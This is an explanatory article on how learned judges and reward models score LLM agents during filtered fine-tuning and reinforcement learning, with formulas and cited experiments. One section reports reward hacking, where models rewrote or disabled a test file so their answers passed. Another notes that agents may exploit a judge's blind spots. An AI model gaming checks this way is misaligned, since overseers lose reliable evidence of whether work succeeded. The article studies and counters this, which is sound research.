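# Learned evaluators as critics in the reinforcement learning of LLM agents after supervised fine-tuning on filtered trajectories

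## Policies, trajectories, evaluators and the two meanings of "critic"

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to a browser, a terminal or another tool. It gets each result back as text or a screenshot, then picks its next command. Developers often train such agents in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recordings of attempts that passed some filter. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Sometimes a program can compute the score, for instance by running tests on code the agent wrote. When no program can, developers use a second model, called an evaluator, and the agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the evaluator scores attempts incorrectly.

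Papers call this second model a reward model, a verifier, a judge or a critic. "Critic" is ambiguous because it already had a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, for a model with a different role in training.

### A shopping task

Suppose a user asks a web agent to find and order the cheapest stainless steel electric kettle that costs under $60, is rated at least 4.5 stars by 500 or more buyers, and comes with free delivery. This example is invented, but apart from the purchase it resembles the tasks in *DeepShop*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 150 shopping queries. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it by adding product attributes, search filters and sorting preferences to simpler requests.

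The language model under training is the policy. At step $t$, the history $h_t$ contains the user's request, the agent's actions so far and the website's responses. The policy gives each possible next action $a_t$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. An action might be a search for "steel kettle" or a click on the free-delivery filter. Strictly, the model writes each action as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the mathematics applies token by token.

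A trajectory is the full record of one attempt:

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T)$$

Here $x$ is the request, each $o_t$ is an observation such as a screenshot or an error message, and the last action $a_T$ ends the attempt with an answer to the user.

The outcome is what the attempt achieved, in this case whether a qualifying kettle is on order. That is a fact about the shop's order system, and the trajectory is only evidence for it. The agent may report a completed order even though the payment page timed out, or the screenshots may never show how many people rated the kettle.

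An evaluator is any learned model that scores all or part of a trajectory. A reward model is an evaluator whose numerical score is used directly as the reward. A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict, often with reasons. Lyu and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge for their benchmark. It receives the screenshots and the final answer and gives separate verdicts on attributes, filters and sorting. An attempt succeeds only if every kind of requirement in the query passes, so a kettle of the right material with 300 reviews is a failure.

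### What training maximises

Write $R(\tau)$ for the reward that a trajectory earns, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reinforcement learning looks for the weights that give the highest average reward over the trajectories that the policy itself produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

To improve $J$ by small steps one needs its gradient, and at first sight the website is in the way, since nobody can differentiate through an online shop. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard escape. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the website's probabilities for its responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The website's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, and only the policy's own terms remain:

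$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ to make action $a_t$ more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage $A_t$, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the effect is.

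In the simplest form of the derivation, the weight is $R(\tau)$. This gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average but very noisy, so practical methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the action in question. The resulting weight, the advantage, measures how much better the reward was than expected.

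Say the agent tries the kettle task four times and succeeds once, so the average reward is 0.25. Every action in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75, even a pointless detour through the toaster page, while every action in the failures gets −0.25, even setting the filters correctly. These misattributions tend to average out over many tasks, but that takes a lot of attempts.

Two algorithms recur throughout this literature. PPO, proximal policy optimisation, takes several update steps on each batch of trajectories and clips the objective so that there is no gain from pushing an action's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value. Its baseline is usually a learned estimate of the expected reward. GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, keeps the clipping but has the policy attempt each task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, as in the kettle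 example. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group average includes the attempt's own reward, which technically breaks the rule about baselines. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, show that this is harmless, because without the division the result differs from that of a proper baseline only by a constant factor.

### Why the reward has to come from a model

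All of this assumes that $R(\tau)$ is given. That is more or less true for a mathematics problem with a known answer, and it can be true for a web task if the developer owns the website. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes training on cloned sites, where a program queries the clone's database after each attempt. In the kettle example, the program would look up the order and compare it with the constraints, without using a learned evaluator.

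Developers have no such access to a real shop, where prices and stock change from day to day. Many requests also have no single right answer. For these reasons, *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a training framework from Apple, uses GPT-4o to judge web tasks. The paper reports that GPT-4o agrees with human evaluators 88% of the time. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes the same difficulty in office work such as reconciling spreadsheets, where many solutions are acceptable. Writing a check for each task only partly solves the problem, because the check can also be wrong. It may read the wrong column or accept an answer that is close but incorrect.

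Some published benchmarks also have faulty checks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced WebJudge, a judge for web agents, and found that its success rates match human judgement more closely than those from the benchmarks' official rules. Even so, the best version of WebJudge had a precision of 82% on 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks, so nearly one in five of the attempts it accepted had failed.

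Having people score every attempt would be too slow. A typical training run in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training web agents on live sites, needs 43,200 verdicts. A commercial judge model can supply them for about $545. People would need 3,600 hours at five minutes per verdict, and the training run would have to wait for them.

Feedback that users give in passing doesn't fill the gap either. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 152,000 segments of work by coding agents in real use, each running from a user's request until the agent said it was finished. They could tell how much of the agent's code survived into the final version for only 4% of the segments. The signal also arrives late, and it is muddled because several conversations may contribute to one change and users often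 patch the code themselves.

### Two things called a critic

In reinforcement learning proper, a critic is a value function. It estimates the final reward to expect from an unfinished trajectory:

$$V^{\pi}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau) \mid h_t\right]$$

Lambert summarizes the value function as the question "How much reward remains from here?" In the kettle task, the value might be 0.25 at the start, rise to 0.5 after the agent sets the rating filter correctly, and fall to 0.05 when it puts a $75 kettle in the basket and goes to the checkout. These changes make a value function attractive because they can show which step helped and which did harm. In the strict sense, "critic" means a value function, and Venkatraman and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

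The superscript $\pi$ marks the policy whose future performance the value function predicts. The same half-finished trajectory has a higher value for a strong agent than for a weak one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how PPO-style training therefore retrains the critic after every batch to keep up with the changing policy, but keeps the reward model fixed so that the training target doesn't change.

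In the loose sense, a critic is any model that judges another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, trained a critic that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, quoting the answer and commenting on possible problems. The critic of Wang and colleagues takes a coding agent's trace and predicts whether the work succeeded. *SWE-RM* (2025) calls a model with much the same job a "verifier" and a "reward model". Its uses include best-of-n selection, which samples n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning. Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the policy, which can then adapt to the evaluator's mistakes.

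The two senses should be kept apart because their errors have different effects. If a value function serves only as a baseline, and training still compares its estimate with the reward the attempt received, then a poor estimate makes the gradient noisier but leaves it right on average. An error in the reward changes what training maximises. If the judge accepts kettles with too few reviews, training rewards the agent for buying them, and more training makes the problem worse.

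GRPO has no critic in the strict sense because it replaces the value function with a group average. Yang and colleagues are therefore correct to describe it as "critic-free", even though their training runs use an evaluator, a judge that scores every completed attempt.

An evaluator can reason in text, as a judge does, and still be a value function. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trains a critic that reasons this way and then rates the likelihood of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. The critic is a value function because it forecasts how an unfinished attempt will end under the current policy. The paper also found that even GPT-5 was a poor value function when it had too little information about the agent whose success it was predicting.

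"Critic" can also mean a model that advises an agent during a task and plays no part in training it. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) pairs a coding agent with a small "critic model" that inspects the trajectory every five or ten steps and adds advice to the agent's context, for example that it is repeating a command that keeps failing. The advice raised the share of solved tasks by 5.6 to 16 percentage points across six agents. The critic supplies neither a reward nor a value, and the agents' weights stayed frozen, so each agent performs no better than before once the critic is removed.

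### The pipeline from start to finish

The work of Yang and colleagues contains every stage of the usual pipeline, and their policy is small, with four billion parameters.

1. Collect attempts. A much larger "teacher" model made four attempts at each of 15,601 web tasks.
2. Filter them. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, marked each attempt as a success or a failure. From one subset of the tasks the researchers then kept the shortest success for each task and capped the number of tasks per website. This left 412 trajectories from 70 sites.
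3. Imitate the survivors. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the small model gives to the teacher's recorded responses. With the filter in front of it, this step is filtered fine-tuning, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning.
4. Roll out the policy. The fine-tuned model makes its own attempts at some 2,200 tasks on live websites, several per task. These tasks come from the same collection as those in step 1, after a stricter weeding-out of near-duplicates. Over the whole of training the attempts came to about 54,000 trajectories.
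5. Score each trajectory. The judge receives the instruction, the final response, recent screenshots and the history of actions. A trajectory earns a positive reward only if the judge accepts it and the agent's commands were in the required format. Repeated format errors earn a negative reward and everything else earns zero.
6. Update the policy. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and adjusts the weights, using only the tokens that the policy itself wrote. Training then goes back to step 4 with the new policy.
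7. Check the result against a gold measure, the best available test of real success, which plays no part in training.

Steps 2 and 5 here use the same judge, and Kar and colleagues also use one judge for both. If the judge overlooks a type of failure, the policy can therefore first learn it by imitation and then be rewarded for it.

The quality of the gold measure varies a lot between fields. For coding, Gandhi and colleagues use a fairly strong one, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The agent's fix must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the reported bug and one that checks that unrelated code still works. For the kettle, the equivalent would be a person who opens the order confirmation and checks it against the request. Yang and colleagues use three web benchmarks, including DeepShop, and follow each one's standard protocol. DeepShop's gold measure is itself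 a learned evaluator, a GPT-4o judge that agreed with human judges on overall success in 86% of cases. It comes from the same company as the judge that supplied the rewards, so the two may well miss some of the same errors.

Even an imperfect check of this kind can reveal a bad reward. Yang and colleagues repeated the training with an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge instead of GPT-4.1. Training rewards were higher, but success on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark was substantially lower, so a comparison of training rewards alone would have ranked the worse agent first.

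## Supervised fine-tuning on filtered trajectories

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes. A small model that almost never completes a web task almost never earns a reward, so it has very little to learn from. The model is therefore fine-tuned on filtered trajectories first, so that it completes some tasks when reinforcement learning begins.

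### Collecting attempts

The recorded attempts can come from a stronger teacher model. In *MARATHONER*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) turned proposed code changes on GitHub into programming tasks and had the model Kimi K3 attempt them. They ran it in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) so that the student model would not depend on the quirks of one. They kept only attempts that passed every unit test. This also removed tasks with broken environments or impossible tests, because no attempt at them could pass.

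An agent can also generate its own data. *InfoFlow* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used one language model in two roles, a searcher and a summariser of search results, and had the pair make two attempts at each of 18,000 research questions. It kept the attempts with correct answers, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then removed those that had reached the answer by luck or faulty reasoning. About 3,450 of the 36,000 attempts remained. Fine-tuning a smaller searcher and the summariser on them raised the pair's average success on an evaluation set from 17.2% to 34.3%.

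Developers can repeat the cycle by sampling new trajectories from the improved model. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, adds each round's accepted trajectories to the earlier ones. It restarts fine-tuning from the original base model each round to keep the model from drifting.

### Choosing what to keep

The obvious filter keeps only successful trajectories, and it helps. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained agents to do machine-learning research and got better results with trajectories that beat a baseline program than with an unfiltered set.

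When choosing trajectories for fine-tuning, how the agent worked can matter as much as whether it succeeded. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared two training sets of 5,000 trajectories, one drawn at random from attempts with correct outcomes and the other chosen for high process-quality scores. The process-based set produced better agents at all three model sizes. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), filtering on behaviour alone led to an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for filtering on outcomes alone. However, that paper's evidence is mixed, because the outcome filter improved results in eight of twelve settings and the behaviour filter in seven.

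Some filters keep unfinished work. The reviewing prompt in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) allows an attempt that stops honestly at an obstacle to count as a useful demonstration. This is useful because a training set of only successes has no examples of an agent reporting that it is stuck.

Developers also disagree about trajectory length. Yang and colleagues kept the shortest successful trajectory for each task, which favours direct routes. *Iris* (2026), a search agent, discards successes with too few tool calls, because an agent learns little about searching from a question that one lookup can answer.

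The last filtering step is to remove duplicates, since a trajectory that appears ten times counts ten times in training. *Iris* drops only exact copies and keeps different attempts at the same question. Yang and colleagues deduplicate the tasks instead. They convert each instruction into a vector with an embedding model, then drop any task whose vector is too similar to that of a task already kept.

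### The loss

Let $D^+$ be the set of trajectories that passed the filter. Fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D^+} \sum_t \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the agent's action at step $t$, and $a_{t,<j}$ stands for the tokens before it in the same action. Lowering this loss makes each token in the recording more probable, given everything that came before it.

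The sum includes only tokens that the agent wrote. The model reads web pages, error messages and other tool outputs as part of the history $h_t$, but it is not trained to predict them. The training code multiplies each token's loss by a mask, which is 1 for the agent's tokens and 0 for the rest. Without the mask, most of the training would go into predicting what the shop displays, because a page of kettle listings has many more tokens than the short command that clicks on one of them.

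### When imitation is a policy-gradient step

Suppose the policy itself makes $n$ attempts, and let $R(\tau_i)$ be 1 if the filter accepts attempt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. One gradient step on the loss, divided by $n$, moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

This is the sampled version of the policy gradient from the previous section, with the reward in place of the advantage. So one step of filtered fine-tuning on the model's own samples is a step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline. *STaR* (2022) pointed this out for a method that trains a model on its own correct reasoning. Dividing by the number of accepted attempts instead of $n$ changes the size of the step but not its direction.

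Without a baseline, failures get weight 0 instead of the negative weight they had in the kettle example, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid what it did in them. But ignoring failures keeps training stable because, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains, an objective without negative examples has an upper bound. An objective that lowers the log-probability of failures can keep improving forever, because log-probability can fall without limit.

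The equivalence holds only for the first step, because later steps use data from an older version of the policy. Extra selection rules also break it. For example, keeping only one success per task gives equal weight to a task the policy solves four times out of four and a task it solves once, although the first should count four times as much.

With a teacher the equivalence fails from the start, because the samples come from the wrong distribution. Write $\mu$ for the teacher's policy. The average fine-tuning step is then

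$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mu(\tau)}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The fraction on the right, which does not appear in the true policy gradient, is large for successes that are common for the teacher and rare for the student. Suppose using the shop's filters and reading through the listings are both reliable ways to find the kettle. The teacher uses the filters in 60% of its attempts and reads the listings in 5%, while the student uses the filters in 1% and reads the listings in 20%. The policy gradient would weight reading the listings over using the filters by 20 to 1, whereas imitating the teacher favors the filters by 12 to 1.

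This is also why teacher data is useful, since the student would take a long time to discover what passes the filters by itself. But training may push the student hard to reproduce sequences to which it assigns very low probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of weight for fine-tuning on a single reference answer, where it becomes $1/\pi_\theta$, and attributes poor generalisation to it. The proposed remedy multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 for ordinary fine-tuning. It is unclear whether agents would benefit as much, because the experiments covered mathematics, code and image-based reasoning rather than long sequences of tool use.

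*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that imitating a filtered teacher maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The proof rewrites the student's success rate as an average over the teacher's samples, weighted by $u = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, and then applies the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which leaves the fine-tuning objective plus a constant. The two sides are equal only when $u = 1$, where student and teacher give a trajectory the same probability. When $u$ is far from 1, the bound is loose, and a falling loss does not guarantee a rising success rate.

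### How many accepted attempts really succeeded

So far $R$ has meant acceptance by the filter, and a learned filter makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that truly succeed, $a$ the share of successes that the filter accepts, and $b$ the share of failures that it accepts. The share of real successes in the kept set, the filter's precision, is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose a filter accepts 85% of successes and 15% of failures. If 30% of attempts succeed, out of 1,000 attempts it keeps 255 successes and 105 failures, so about 71% of the kept trajectories are real successes. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the same filter keeps 85 successes and 135 failures. Precision falls to about 39%, so most of the trajectories the model then imitates are failures.

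The filter is therefore least precise on hard tasks, where developers most want more data. Resampling a hard task until the filter accepts an attempt does not help, because if the teacher cannot do the task at all, every attempt the filter accepts is a failure. To reach 90% precision at a 10% success rate, this filter would have to accept only about 1% of failed attempts, down from 15%.

If a second check like the one Luo and colleagues used had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, it would raise precision at a 10% success rate from 39% to 78%, but the filter would discard 28% of the real successes. Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

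Papers often report agreement with human judges instead of precision, for which it is a poor substitute. When 10% of attempts succeed, a filter that rejects everything agrees with a perfect judge 90% of the time. In the work of Kar and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with human judges 88% of the time and also selected the 51,700 demonstrations from the attempts of a 32-billion-parameter teacher. If it errs equally often on successes and failures, and half of the teacher's attempts succeeded, then about 6,200 of the demonstrations are failures, and more if the success rate was lower.

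The best measurements check accepted and rejected trajectories separately. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators rescored 480 trajectories that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They found 475 full and five partial successes among the accepted trajectories, and 25 successes among the rejected ones, which shows that a learned judge can filter well in some settings. *ANCHOR* (2026), which also generates data for agents that operate graphical interfaces, found agreement in only 87 of 100 cases.

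Human labels also contain errors. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web trajectories, chosen from the best-looking of those that annotators had marked as successes, and found that eight were failures. In one, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured by a desktop screenshot but picked one with a phone screenshot.

### What selection by a critic adds

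Wang and colleagues tested whether a learned evaluator can choose good training data. They built three training sets of equal size from recordings of real work on the coding platform OpenHands, then fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter coding model on each. The first set was a random sample. Their evaluator, a critic in the loose sense trained on the same kind of recordings, chose the second set by predicted success. The third set contained 3,673 segments of work whose code had survived in full into the final version, so its selection was based on real outcomes.

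| Training data | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 of 500 | 46.6% |
| Random | 231 of 500 | 46.2% |
| Selected by the critic | 239 of 500 | 47.8% |
| Real outcome labels | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

The critic's selection beat the base model by six tasks out of 500 (1.2 points) and random selection by eight tasks. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the critic's choices helped. On the same benchmark, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) found that two runs of one unchanged model can differ by as much as 4.8 points.

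The outcome labels did better, with a gain of 19 tasks, though even this is within that range. A segment can only have a survival label if it led to committed code, so the labelled set leaves out conversations in which the agent only answered a question or explored the code. Some of the gain may come from this difference in the type of work rather than from quality.

### Keeping the good steps of failed attempts

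Filtering whole trajectories discards many good steps. An agent may read the right files and reproduce a bug correctly, then write a faulty fix. In the coding trajectories that Slinko and colleagues used, 61% of attempts had failed. They manually reviewed 20 trajectories and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes.

Their method, step rejection fine-tuning, adds a weight to each step in the loss:

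$$\mathcal{L}_W(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau} \sum_t w_t \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j})$$

Every step of a successful attempt has weight 1. For failed attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Harmful steps have weight 0, so the model doesn't learn to make those mistakes. They stay in the history that the model reads, so it still learns from the steps in which the agent notices and repairs a mistake.

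The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures and ran each resulting agent seven times on SWE-bench Verified. The agent trained on successes alone solved 30.9% of the tasks on average. Adding the failures unmasked lowered this to 28.5%, while adding them with the harmful steps masked raised it to 32.2%. The 1.3-point gain over successes alone is small, and two models trained identically apart from the random seed differed by 1.1 points on average. A second comparison is more convincing because it repeated the training. Over five training runs on failures only, masking raised the average from 28.5% to 29.7%.

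Surprisingly, masking worked despite poor labels. On 444 hand-labelled steps, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. When the researchers also masked steps in successful attempts, the result dropped to 29.4%. A noisy step filter seems worth using on attempts that would otherwise be discarded, but risky on attempts already known to be good. *Iris* masks steps within successful trajectories, but limits this to 10% of the agent's turns.

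Failures were surprisingly good training data. Training on them alone, with no mask, raised the share of tasks the base model solved from 7.0% to about 28%. The student apparently lacked mainly basic competence with the tools, which a capable teacher shows even when it fails. A few ordinary failures that pass a filter may therefore do little harm.

### How much to imitate before reinforcement learning

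The main purpose of this stage is to prepare the policy for reinforcement learning, and a policy that imitates the trajectories better is not always a better starting point. Yang and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning from four versions of their small web agent: the base model, one fine-tuned for one pass through the 412 selected trajectories, one fine-tuned for three passes through the same 412, and one fine-tuned for three passes through about 1,900 trajectories. All the fine-tuned versions did better than the base model, but the one trained on 1,900 trajectories stopped improving early and finished below the one trained for three passes on 412.

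The researchers suspect that more imitation training left the policy less able to change. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the larger set was also less carefully selected and covered a broader mix of tasks. But it does show that adding demonstrations can make the final agent worse.

Leaving out the fine-tuning was worse still, especially on hard tasks. Reinforcement learning added 22.3 points on the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web when it started from the fine-tuned model, but only 2.3 points when it started from the base model. The likely reason is that under GRPO a policy learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, because all the rewards equal the group average and every advantage is zero. Even a modest improvement from fine-tuning can therefore give the policy many more tasks to learn from. A policy that succeeds 2% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success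 in eight attempts, compared with 73% for a policy that succeeds 15% of the time.

Kar and colleagues found a similar pattern with 51,700 trajectories, 125 times as many. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best at all three model sizes, and the fine-tuning mattered most for the smaller models. Their comparison varied the training stages but not the filter, so it doesn't show how much the judge's selection contributed.

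### One evaluator in both stages

When the same judge filters the fine-tuning data and scores attempts during reinforcement learning, as in these two web projects, the policy can first imitate errors the judge misses and then be rewarded for repeating them. The reward curve doesn't reveal the problem because the judge scores the faulty attempts as successes throughout.

Imitation matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy tries. If the policy exploits a flaw in the judge once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of 54,000 attempts may never include the exploit. If imitation raises the rate to one in 100, the run will include it hundreds of times.

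*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a number puzzle in which the model could also edit the test that checked its answer. OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The same test then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

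Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the puzzle. When the models were fine-tuned first, several of those six also learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating in 96% of its answers, almost always by disabling the check in the test file. The test had the same flaw without fine-tuning, but this model exploited it only after seeing examples. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, even with fine-tuning.

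The researchers then removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the flawed test as the reward. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model correctly solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. The filter was a program and each attempt was a single answer, so the numbers may not carry over to learned judges and long trajectories. The mechanism requires only that both stages share a flaw that the policy can learn to exploit. A shared judge doesn't always make training fail, since Yang and colleagues' agent still improved on benchmarks that used other checks.

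The experiment suggests checking the demonstrations with something other than the evaluator that will later give the reward. At five minutes each, a person could review all 412 trajectories of Yang and colleagues in about 34 hours, while reviewing those from a whole reinforcement learning run would take 3,600 hours. Spot checks are less reliable. If 1.2% of the trajectories exploit a flaw, a random sample of 50 will more likely than not include none of them.

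## How the evaluator is trained

A language model can act as an evaluator without special training, but small models do it badly. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model attempt each task five times, then asked the same model to pick the best attempt. Its picks averaged 52.1 across nine kinds of task, slightly less than the 52.7 the agent got from a single attempt. After the researchers trained the model to predict rewards, its picks averaged 61.5.

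Untrained evaluators are often too lenient. In *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026), an off-the-shelf 30-billion-parameter model rejected only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts at coding tasks.

Training an evaluator takes a set of attempts, a label for each, and a loss that pulls the evaluator's output towards the label. The evaluators in the table come from coding, web browsing and question answering, the last from *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator learns to predict whatever its labels measure, and none of these labels measures success exactly.

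| Evaluator | Input | Label | Loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (*SWE-RM*) | Trajectory and final code change | Unit tests | Cross-entropy on one token | Number from 0 to 1 |
| Distilled judge (Yang and colleagues) | Request, actions, recent screenshots, answer | GPT-4.1's reasons and verdict | Next-token prediction | Reasons and verdict |
| Judge trained in two stages (Hu and Chong) | Task and trajectory | Unit tests, plus GPT-5.5's reasons for some | Next-token prediction, then GRPO | Reasons and verdict |
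| Ranking model (Gong and colleagues) | Question and trajectory | Which of two versions is better | Bradley-Terry | Number on an open scale |
| Rubric critic (Wang and colleagues) | One segment of work | Surviving code, plus 24 behavioural features | Joint prediction of both | Success score and features |

### A classifier that answers YES or NO

*SWE-RM* reduces evaluation to a one-word answer. The prompt contains the full record of a coding attempt and the resulting code change, and asks whether the assistant resolved the user's request. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer, YES or NO. If $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$ are the log-probabilities that the trained model gives to the two words, the score is

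$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}$$

A model that gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2 produces a score $r$ of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The average loss is lowest when $r$ equals the actual share of successes among trajectories that the model can't tell apart. The score may therefore be readable as a probability of success, as long as new trajectories resemble the ones in training.

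To get the labels, the researchers ran agents based on three models (Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder) on tasks from four public collections. About 100,000 of the more than 400,000 trajectories were usable. They labeled a trajectory a success if its code passed the task's "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed.

The evaluator is prompted to judge whether a change meets the user's request, but its training labels come from test results. These can disagree because tests taken from GitHub are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported issue. The evaluator never sees the tests, so the unusual requirements of a single test mostly act as noise. Problems that many tests fail to check for are worse, because the evaluator can learn to overlook them too. For example, if fail-to-pass tests alone determine the label,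 a change that fixes the bug but breaks another feature is labeled a success, and the evaluator learns to ignore the damage.

The researchers also dropped every task that no agent had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague instructions. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes tasks that were just too hard. The evaluator then trains on few examples of what agents do when they can't solve a task.

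### Choosing the classifier's training data

*SWE-RM* reports how the amount and mix of data affect three measures of the evaluator. It computes them on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The first is the share of tasks solved when the evaluator picks one of the 32 attempts. The second is AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The third is calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the success rates.

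When the evaluator was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, giving it more attempts to choose from could make its choices worse. A larger pool is more likely to contain a failed attempt with a mistakenly high score, and the evaluator selects the attempt with the highest score. Selection improved as the training set grew to about 25,000 examples and improved little beyond that. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times the error with 100,000.

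The ratio of successes to failures mattered for calibration and hardly at all for ranking. These are the results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, with the total amount of training data held constant:

| Successes to failures | AUC | Calibration error | Solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
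| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The calibration errors probably arise because the evaluator learns a baseline success rate from its training data. Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds in 67% of single attempts, so an attempt with no clear signs of success or failure should score 0.67. An evaluator trained on one success for every eight failures would score it 0.11. The difference of 0.56 is close to the measured error of 0.541, although the pattern isn't perfect, since a 1:4 ratio of successes to failures did better than 1:2.

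If this is right, 2:1 is a good ratio for this agent but not a general rule. The same evaluator would be overconfident about an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, and a policy's success rate changes during reinforcement learning. Picking the best of several attempts can hide this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so evaluators that are equally good at picking the best attempt can differ greatly as rewards.

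Training the evaluator on trajectories from different policies improved its ranking. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, an evaluator trained on a mixture of that model's trajectories and Claude's had an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.727 when trained on Qwen's alone and 0.728 when trained on Claude's alone. The other measures did not clearly favor the mixture. The evaluator trained only on Qwen's trajectories had the lowest calibration error, and the attempts it selected solved 71.0% of the tasks, against 70.2% for the mixture, a difference of four tasks.

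Mixing task collections helped ranking even less. Training on SWE-rebench, the best single collection, gave an AUC of 0.774 on this agent's attempts. Adding two other collections improved calibration but lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.766.

The evaluator's context length had a much clearer effect. Most earlier evaluators for coding agents were limited to 32,000 tokens, and most attempts at these tasks are longer than that.

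| Context length (tokens) | Trajectories that fit | Solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.5% | 66.8% |
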